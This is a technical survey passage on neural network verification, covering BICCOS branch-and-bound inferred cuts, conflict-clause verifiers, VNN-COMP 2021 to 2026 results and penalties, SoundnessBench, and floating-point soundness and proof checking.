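Branch and bound can itself supply such cuts. Whenever the verifier closes a subproblem, it has shown that one combination of neuron states contains no counterexample. β-CROWN makes no further use of this result, but BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening), a method by Zhou and colleagues, turns closed subproblems into inequalities on the indicators. It then bounds the remaining subproblems with a version of GCP-CROWN extended to handle indicators that a split has fixed. BICCOS doesn't need a mixed-integer solver, so it can also find cuts for the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, where CPLEX could not solve even the initial linear program within 200 seconds.

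### From a closed subproblem to a cut

Take a closed subproblem in which the verifier has split some neurons as active and others as inactive. The sum

Σ₍active₎ s + Σ₍inactive₎ (1 − s)

counts how many of these neurons are in the state that the subproblem requires. Inside the subproblem, the count equals the number of splits. For any other combination of states, at least one neuron differs, so the count is at least one lower. Requiring the lower count, and cancelling the number of inactive neurons on both sides, gives the cut

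Σ₍active₎ s − Σ₍inactive₎ s ≤ (number active) − 1.

Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 in the running network, then splits neuron 2 in the active child. The subproblem with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive has a bound of 1.6, so the verifier closes it. The resulting cut, s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0, excludes s₁ = 1 together with s₂ = 0.

This cut removes some states that the network can actually reach, whereas a mixed-integer solver's cuts keep all of them. For example, it excludes the input (0, 1), where neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive and f = 2.6. Excluding such inputs is safe because the verifier has already proved that f is at least zero throughout the subproblem, so the cut removes no counterexamples.

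Any bound computed with the cut therefore applies only to the states that remain. Suppose the verifier had instead closed the subproblem "neuron 2 active", whose bound is 0.1. The cut would be s₂ ≤ 0, and it would raise the bound at the root to 1.6. The true minimum of f is 0.1, so 1.6 is not a lower bound on f over the whole box. It still proves the property, because f is at least zero on the excluded states and at least 1.6 on the others. In general, only the smaller of zero and the new bound is a lower bound on the global minimum.

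The verifier may use earlier cuts when it proves a later subproblem. This reasoning is not circular, because each cut excludes only states the verifier proved safe before adding it.

### Why the raw cut has no effect in its own tree

After closing "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive", the verifier still has the subproblem "neuron 1 inactive" open, with a bound of −0.15. In that subproblem, s₁ = 0, so the cut becomes s₂ ≥ 0, which was already true. In the subproblem with both neurons active, the cut becomes 0 ≤ 0, so it adds no constraint there either.

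The same happens in every tree. The path to any open subproblem separates from the path to the closed one at some split, where it fixes that neuron in the opposite state. The number of neurons whose states match the closed subproblem is therefore at least one below the maximum, so the cut holds automatically.

In a new tree with different splits, the cut can exclude points from the relaxation, because its neurons may still be undecided. A cut that involves many neurons is still weak, however. A cut from ten active neurons requires their indicators to add up to at most 9, so each indicator can still be 0.9 in the relaxation.

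### Dropping unneeded splits

A subproblem can often be verified without every split on its path. In the running network, the verifier can drop the split on neuron 1 and bound the subproblem where only neuron 2 is fixed as inactive. The bound is still 1.6, so the cut shortens to −s₂ ≤ −1, or s₂ ≥ 1, which means that any counterexample must have neuron 2 active.

This cut does affect the subproblem "neuron 1 inactive", where neuron 2 has no split. Since l = −2, the relaxation has v̂₂ ≤ v₂ + 2(1 − s₂). The verifier adds the cut as λ(1 − s₂) and the split on neuron 1 as βv₁, which gives

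f ≥ 1.6 − v₂ − 2(1 − s₂) + λ(1 − s₂) + βv₁.

Setting λ = 2 cancels the indicator, and setting β = 0.5 leaves 1.6 + 1.5x₂. The minimum of this expression is positive (0.1), so the verifier closes the subproblem without splitting neuron 2 again.

A shortened cut takes effect in subproblems that branched off from the verified one at a neuron the cut no longer includes. In this example, it makes up for mistakenly splitting neuron 1 first. Shorter cuts also exclude more combinations of neuron states, since a cut with k neurons rules out one in 2ᵏ of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a cut on a subset of the splits implies the longer cut.

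The verifier has to prove each shortened set again, because dropping a split enlarges the subproblem. If it had dropped neuron 2 instead, the cut would have been s₁ ≤ 0, which assumes that every state with neuron 1 active is safe. The bound for that subproblem is −0.15, which does not prove the property there, so the verifier must reject the cut. If the property is false, skipping this check could remove the only counterexamples.

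### How the multipliers guide the choice

Testing every subset of the splits would take far too long, so BICCOS selects a subset with a heuristic based on two quantities. The first is the multiplier on the split constraint, which plays the same role as β in β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues call it μ for an active split and τ for an inactive one. The second is an influence score, which measures how much the lower bound rose when the verifier made the split.

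BICCOS keeps every split with a positive multiplier. Among those with a multiplier of zero, it drops the ones with the lowest scores, using a threshold of 50% in the experiments. It then recomputes the bound with only the remaining splits. If the bound is still at least zero, the smaller set gives a new cut. The procedure can repeat, but in the experiments it ran at most once per subproblem, and only in the first 40 rounds of the search.

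BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts when possible. For example, adding s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 and s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0 gives 2s₁ ≤ 1, which implies s₁ ≤ 0 because s₁ is an integer.

A split with a zero multiplier can be dropped without loosening the bound if the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass is positive, because the unsplit neuron can take the slope α = 1 or α = 0 and give the same line. If the coefficient is negative, dropping the split brings back the upper edge of the triangle, which can loosen the bound. Neuron 2 in the running network has a negative coefficient and a zero multiplier, but its split raised the bound from −0.15 to 1.6. The influence score is needed to identify such neurons.

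A split can also have a positive multiplier and contribute nothing. In the leaf "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive", the best multiplier for neuron 1 is 1, and the leaf closes only if this multiplier is at least about 0.47. But the multiplier only cancels the effect of the split forcing the slope to 1. The rule as published would therefore keep neuron 1 and miss the cut s₂ ≥ 1, although neuron 1's influence score is zero. Zhou and colleagues warn that a split with a zero multiplier may still matter elsewhere, but they do not discuss the opposite error. This error cannot make a result unsound, but it can leave cuts longer than necessary.

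### Several trees and a different search order

BICCOS begins by growing several trees at once, because a cut from one tree applies in all the others, and even a raw cut can help there. In the experiments, this multi-tree search ran for five rounds. Each round tried several alternative splits on the 50 subproblems with the highest lower bounds, producing 400 new subproblems.

When this phase ends, the verifier discards every tree except the one it has expanded most often, on the assumption that this tree is closest to a proof, but it keeps the cuts from all the trees.

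BICCOS then works through the chosen tree breadth first, taking the subproblems with the fewest splits, which produce the shortest cuts. In β-CROWN, the order doesn't affect the size of the tree when the property is true, because every subproblem has to be closed and none affects the others. With inferred cuts, an early proof near the root can save work in many other parts of the tree.

### Results on the same hardware

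Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on the machine they used for BICCOS, which had an H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores. All three methods used the FSB branching rule. The first table gives the number of properties proved and the average time on benchmarks from the verification competition.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 23.3 s | 25, 32.1 s | 26, 59.8 s | 29 |
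| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 70, 17.5 s | 69, 19.1 s | 72, 13.4 s | 95 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119, 15.5 s | 119, 19.3 s | 125, 12.7 s | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135, 28.9 s | 134, 31.6 s | 140, 13.9 s | 157 |

On each of the three benchmarks with large networks, BICCOS proves two to six more properties than β-CROWN, whereas solver cuts had added none. The gain is small compared with the number of properties still undecided. On cifar100-2024, β-CROWN leaves 49 properties undecided and BICCOS leaves 43.

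(The limit for oval22 is uncertain. The same paper gives it as 29 in one table and as 90% of 30 instances, which is 27, in another.)

The second table shows verified accuracy in percent on the seven smaller networks from the earlier comparisons, with 200 images each and a limit of 200 seconds. It also reports results for the parts of BICCOS separately. The default automatic version uses the size of the problem to determine whether to add multi-tree search, cuts from CPLEX, or both.

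| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Inferred cuts only | With multi-tree search | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
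| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

The automatic version improves most over GCP-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv, where it verifies 11 more images, and on the MNIST network, where it verifies 10 more. Inferred cuts alone reach the upper limit on the MNIST network.

Most of this improvement comes from the inferred cuts, but solver cuts add to it on small networks. On oval22, inferred cuts alone prove 22 properties, three fewer than GCP-CROWN. The automatic version, which also uses solver cuts, proves 26, evidently because the two kinds of cut exclude different points from the relaxation.

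Multi-tree search contributes much less than Zhou and colleagues claim. They write that it significantly boosts performance and cite the 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but that figure belongs to the automatic version. Multi-tree search alone raises the result from 52.0% to 52.5%, or one image. Across the seven networks, it gains one image on two and loses one or two on two others. It also proves one fewer property on oval22 and two fewer on cifar100-2024. The ablation does not test breadth-first order or the dropping of splits separately.

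### Search size and overhead

On hard properties of the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, the average number of subproblems is about 63,800 with β-CROWN, 28,600 with GCP-CROWN, 18,600 with inferred cuts alone, and 9,900 with the automatic version of BICCOS. BICCOS uses few cuts, on average between 91 and 169 per property across the benchmarks, while CPLEX generated about 5,600 on the oval benchmark.

Inferred cuts do not always shrink the tree. On CNN-A-Mix-4, they raise the average from about 1,600 subproblems to 26,600. Each average covers only the properties that the method proved, so a method that proves more of the hard ones can have a larger average. On tinyimagenet-2024, the average number of subproblems hardly changes (907 and 903), so a smaller tree is unlikely to explain why the average time there halved.

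Multi-tree search takes about 2 to 10 seconds. Dropping splits and proving the shortened sets again adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties, which run for a few hundred rounds. The verifier often finishes easy properties before most of this work begins. With a very short time limit, however, it may use up its time on cuts and stop before they help.

### Conflict clauses in other verifiers

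SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied, have long used a similar idea. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a conflict clause that forbids that combination. The cut s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0 corresponds to the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active".

NeuralSAT applies this to neural networks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes a verifier in which one component chooses neuron states and learns clauses, while another uses an approximation of the network to check whether those states are possible. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), NeuralSAT used Gurobi for its linear programs. It also restarts its search from time to time, beginning a new tree where clauses from the old one can have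 an effect.

A clause that forbids two neurons from being active together has no effect until the verifier fixes one of them as active, which forces the other to be inactive. The cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 expresses the same constraint but tightens the relaxation even while both neurons are undecided. Zhou and colleagues add that clause learners treat each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, so they cannot make full use of bound propagation to shorten the clauses they learn.

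PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a later verifier that connects the verifier Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, shows that a clause learner can still use the network's arithmetic to shorten clauses. When Marabou proves a subproblem impossible, the proof is a weighted sum of the network's equations that contradicts the bounds on the variables. PICID traces each bound used in the sum back to its source, through any earlier deductions, and includes in the clause only the splits that the proof used.

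This can succeed where the multiplier rule in BICCOS fails. In the leaf "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive", the proof uses only v̂₁ ≥ 0, which holds for every ReLU, and v̂₂ ≤ 0, which comes from the split on neuron 2. These two facts give the clause "neuron 2 is active" without another bounding pass.

On four sets of small networks, with 64 to 1,024 neurons, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. This compares average times on true properties that all the tested methods solved. PICID proved 95 aircraft-control properties, while that version of Marabou proved 82. PICID also uses a different rule for choosing splits, so the improvement can't be attributed to the clauses alone. NeuralSAT proved 135 properties from the same set. Isac and colleagues attribute this to faster approximate bounds, whose results are harder to turn into detailed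 proofs.

Clauses can also carry over from one verification problem to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reuses them when the new problem has a smaller input set, since a combination that was impossible on the larger set remains impossible. To find the largest safe perturbation of an image, for example, a verifier tests many values of ε, and it can reuse clauses from a larger ε when testing a smaller one. Reusing clauses cut the average time on an MNIST network from 316 to 234 seconds. On problems that the verifier divided by splitting the input, it cut the average from 84 to 44 seconds. In each MNIST task, the verifier recorded about 107 clauses, but the inherited clauses closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

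### Shortening cuts by looking ahead

BICCOS and PICID infer constraints only after the search closes a subproblem. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) derives them before the search begins. Its method fixes each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bounding pass each time. If a pass rules out counterexamples with the neuron in one state, any counterexample must have it in the other. If fixing one neuron forces a second one into a particular state, the method records the implication. On the running network, the first pass with neuron 2 inactive would give a bound of 1.6 and rule out that state.

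The method then uses the recorded implications to shorten cuts. It removes any split that follows from the others and checks whether the implications already contradict a smaller set of splits. If neither step determines the cut, the method starts with no splits and adds them back one at a time, beginning with those that tightened the bounds most, regardless of their multipliers. As soon as the bounding pass closes the subproblem, the splits added so far become the cut.

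In Marabou, where the method shortens PICID's clauses, the number of true properties proved rose from 99 to 124 on the aircraft-control networks and from 102 to 137 on MNIST. On a set of language-processing networks, it rose from 242 to 266, but the verifier found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order.

The gains over BICCOS in α,β-CROWN are much smaller. The next table shows the number of properties proved out of 200, alongside the counts implied by Zhou and colleagues' own results.

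| Benchmark | BICCOS, run by Davis and Wu | BICCOS with lookahead | β-CROWN, run by Zhou and colleagues | BICCOS with inferred cuts only, run by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 95 | 104 |
| TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 135 | 140 |

Lookahead took at most 6% of the total time. On CNN-B-Adv, it reduced the average number of subproblems from about 9,100 to 2,700 but settled only two more properties.

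The difference between the two runs of BICCOS is larger than the gain from lookahead. The numbers of counterexamples match the upper limits in Zhou and colleagues' tables, so the properties appear to be the same. But in Davis and Wu's run, BICCOS proves about as many properties as β-CROWN did in Zhou and colleagues' run. On CNN-B-Adv it proves nine fewer than in the original run, despite a time limit of 350 seconds instead of 200. Davis and Wu used an older GPU, an A100, and their settings may have differed in other ways. They did not run β-CROWN without cuts on the same machine, so we can't tell from their results how much the inferred cuts contributed in their run.

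## Competition results and wrong answers, 2021 to 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost, which avoids some of these difficulties in comparing tools. But the competition ranks whole programs, so its rankings don't isolate the effect of any one technique, and the organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance.

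### How a tool earns points

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Each team chooses one of three types of Amazon cloud machine, including one with a 24 GB GPU and 32 virtual processors and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The proposer of a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. Teams fix their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test sets (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

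*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives the current scoring rules. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then rescale the totals on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight. A negative total counts as zero. There has been no bonus for speed since 2025.

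A tool that reports a property as false must supply an input that violates it, but a tool that reports a property as proved need not supply evidence. A reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Six wins for α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that contains β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, has won every year since 2021. That year Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, counted twelve teams. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) credits α,β-CROWN with the highest total score and with first place in five categories. Its developers list the wins from 2021 to 2025 in the slides for *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. The 2021 entry did not yet include GCP-CROWN, so cuts from a mixed-integer solver cannot explain the first win.

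Scores from different years are hard to compare because the problems change. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third among seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

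Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The table shows the top nine in the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and therefore a maximum score of 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
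| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points, or about 3%, ahead of Vibecheck. It also won the smaller extended track, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574. Vibecheck is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

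α,β-CROWN won because of its results on the 17 benchmarks, out of 24, that its team had no part in proposing. It got the full 100 points on each of them. On the seven that its team had proposed, alone or with others, Vibecheck scored slightly more (646.1 against 643.9).

### How much of this is due to multipliers

More than half of the winning margin comes from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN outscored Vibecheck by 38.9 points. These networks use a sign function instead of ReLUs, so ReLU splits did not contribute to that lead. No tool proved any property of them, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 37% of the instances it solved. Multipliers help find counterexamples only indirectly, by improving the linear function that suggests candidate inputs.

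The tool descriptions in the 2026 report show which rivals use related bounds. The description of Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, cites the β-CROWN paper among the techniques implemented. Vibecheck tunes slopes in the style of α-CROWN, but its description does not mention split multipliers. It lists several other techniques, including mixed-integer programming, which enforces split constraints directly, and its own GPU branch-and-bound solver. PyRAT and CORA rely on zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes that enclose the possible neuron values.

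The next table compares five tools by the number of properties they proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 133 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 88 | 89 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 139 | 100 | 75 | 104 |

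On the two image benchmarks, Bright proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, although both draw on β-CROWN and ran on the same type of machine. Vibecheck almost matched α,β-CROWN, apparently without split multipliers. The tool descriptions are short and may leave things out, but these results are still good evidence that split multipliers alone do not produce a top result. Branching rules, cuts, parameter tuning and code quality probably account for much of the difference. The ablations by Wang and colleagues, which change one part of a single program at a time, are much better evidence of what the multipliers contribute.

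The tools barely differ on the first three benchmarks, which have few inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. Each half is again a box, so the closed form for the minimum still applies, and the intermediate bounds tighten because the inputs vary less. The split adds no extra constraint, so it needs no multiplier. In the running network, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes with lower bounds of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which prove the property without any β.

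This method is impractical when there are many inputs. Halving every side of the box gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 image, the number of boxes has 925 digits.

Some benchmarks are easy enough to verify without branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, runs an attack and then one backward pass with tuned slopes, and it never splits. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The gap reflects the combined value of everything α,β-CROWN does beyond tuning slopes, but part of it may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

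α,β-CROWN itself also changed between competitions. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input box that the verifier has already proved safe and then tightens the intermediate bounds. They told Kaulen and colleagues that it cut total running time by over 50% in proofs about the stability of control systems.

On the running network, clipping removes the need for neuron splits and split multipliers. The root's linear function, 0.6 + 0.75x₂, is non-negative wherever x₂ ≥ −0.8, so any counterexample must have x₂ below −0.8. Shrinking the box to that strip raises neuron 2's lower bound l from −2 to −0.2. With the new intermediate bounds and α = 5/11, the backward pass gives a bound of about 0.05, which proves the property.

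### What the penalties catch

In 2026, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties for wrong answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and 8 on SoundnessBench, which reduced its score on both to zero. If it had left those 94 instances unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples as penalties, along with false proofs. Agate, a verifier still in development, received 955 penalties and finished last. Its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

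The opposite error, a false proof, is harder to detect because the scoring rules penalize it only if someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and optimizes from the most promising ones, and its developer calls its proofs unsound. It still got full marks on LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench. Its answers there agree with those of sound methods and are probably right, but the rules would also have accepted wrong ones if nobody had found a counterexample.

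The vision transformer benchmark is more troubling because the competition has no way to confirm the results of ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark's proposers had already removed instances where a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal soundness errors. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, though its 200 proofs here may all be correct.

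### Counterexamples at the boundary

Rounding makes even counterexamples difficult to judge. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking whether an input violated the property. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the property while another found an input that violated it only within the tolerance.

In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted input set, then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had claimed a proof received a penalty. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

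For example, the property f(x) > 0.1 is false for the running network, because f equals exactly 0.1 at (0.5, −1). But in single precision the network's constant 1.6 becomes about 1.60000002, so the computed output is 0.10000002 and the input appears to satisfy the property. The counterexample is correct in exact arithmetic but passes only with the tolerance, and a tool that wrongly claimed to have proved f(x) > 0.1 would keep its points.

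Something similar seems to have happened in the extended track. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. No tool received a penalty, which under these rules means that the counterexample passed only with the tolerance.

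### SoundnessBench

A direct way to test a verifier is to give it false properties whose counterexamples are known but very hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) builds such problems by training networks to make wrong predictions on a few chosen inputs and robust, correct predictions on most others, so that ordinary attacks fail. If a verifier reports that one of these properties holds, the known counterexample shows that the result is wrong.

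The original benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

The 2026 competition included a smaller version with two networks and 60 instances. Results on this version give some indication of whether the faults remain.

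| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN answered every instance and got one wrong. That one answer reduced its lead over Vibecheck by about 27 points, because it also lowered the total against which Vibecheck's score was measured. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so it is not a blind test of their own tool.

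NeuralSAT still had clear problems. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of its code, so the 2026 result may not reflect any later fixes. Marabou did not take part in either year.

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the main track, converts 100 logical formulas into ReLU networks. Its proposer knows which half of the formulas are satisfiable, and so knows every correct answer. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

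### How rounding can produce a false proof

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound in exact arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. These keep about 7 or 16 significant decimal digits, so any operation may round its result.

For example, in the third box from the input split, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, the exact lower bound is 1.2 + 0.6 − 1.8 = 0. Adding these numbers from left to right on a computer gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and −2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, so only the single-precision verifier closes the box. That answer is correct because the property is true here, but rounding could also let through a bound whose exact value is slightly below zero.

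*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the order of operations can also affect the result. Rounding errors can be much larger when big numbers cancel. In single precision, evaluating −16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0 instead of −1, because the format cannot represent −16,777,217 exactly. A large multiplier β can cause a similar problem, because it also multiplies any rounding error in its constraint.

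Jia and Rinard used such errors to produce false proofs in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claim that a trained network was robust. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues also produced false proofs through rounding in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites as earlier work.

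Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's. Even a correct proof about the exact function f does not cover the program that computes f on a particular chip. If that program's rounding error is at most δ for every permitted input, proving f(x) ≥ δ is enough, but someone has to establish that bound.

One answer is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as C code and reasons explicitly about its floating-point operations. The paper introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses it to test eight general software verifiers. Its largest networks are much smaller than the competition's TinyImageNet classifier, which has 3.6 million parameters.

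Among the competition tools, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited the claim to calculations on the CPU.

### Rechecking a proof from its multipliers

Weak duality makes it possible to remove the verifier's rounding errors while still using the GPU. The verifier can search for good values of α, β and λ in fast, inexact arithmetic and save them. A separate program then recomputes the bounds from the saved values, either with exact fractions or with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the values or whether they are optimal.

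For example, in the running network's leaf where both neurons are active, the best β₁ is 0.5. If the verifier had saved 0.49, the checker would get a bound of 0.07 and the proof would still hold.

The checker has to process only the leaves of the tree and confirm that they cover every combination of neuron states. A tree with N leaves has 2N − 2 subproblems below the root, and β-CROWN takes 20 gradient steps on each, so the checker runs about one backward pass for every 40 the verifier runs. Each of the checker's passes would be slower, especially with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators grow from layer to layer.

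The intermediate bounds need the same treatment, because a wrong l or u can produce a relaxation that excludes states the network can actually reach. The verifier must also save the slopes used to compute each of these bounds. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, so checking its intermediate bounds takes at most 6,344 extra passes. β-CROWN reuses the root's intermediate bounds throughout the tree, so the checker would need to make these passes only once.

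Checking cuts is harder, though a simple one like v̂₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ in the running network is easy to confirm. If neuron 2 is inactive, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If it is active, v̂₂ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ + 1. But a cut from CPLEX can combine many constraints and several rounding steps, and CPLEX also derives it in floating-point arithmetic. The checker would need the whole derivation or would have to prove the cut separately. It could at least ignore every cut whose multiplier is zero in all the leaves.

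The cuts in BICCOS are easier to check because each comes from a subproblem that the verifier has closed. The multipliers for that subproblem are the evidence, provided the checker processes the cuts in the order the verifier found them. Rechecking would also expose programming errors, such as the missing constant for fixed indicators in the original GCP-CROWN formula.

Researchers have built checkers for a closely related kind of proof. The one in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, is based on the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative combination of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The coefficients of that combination play the same role as β and λ. Desmartin and colleagues also used Imandra, a theorem prover, to prove that the checker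 itself is sound.

NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs. There seems to be no published checker yet for the α, β and λ that α,β-CROWN computes. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.
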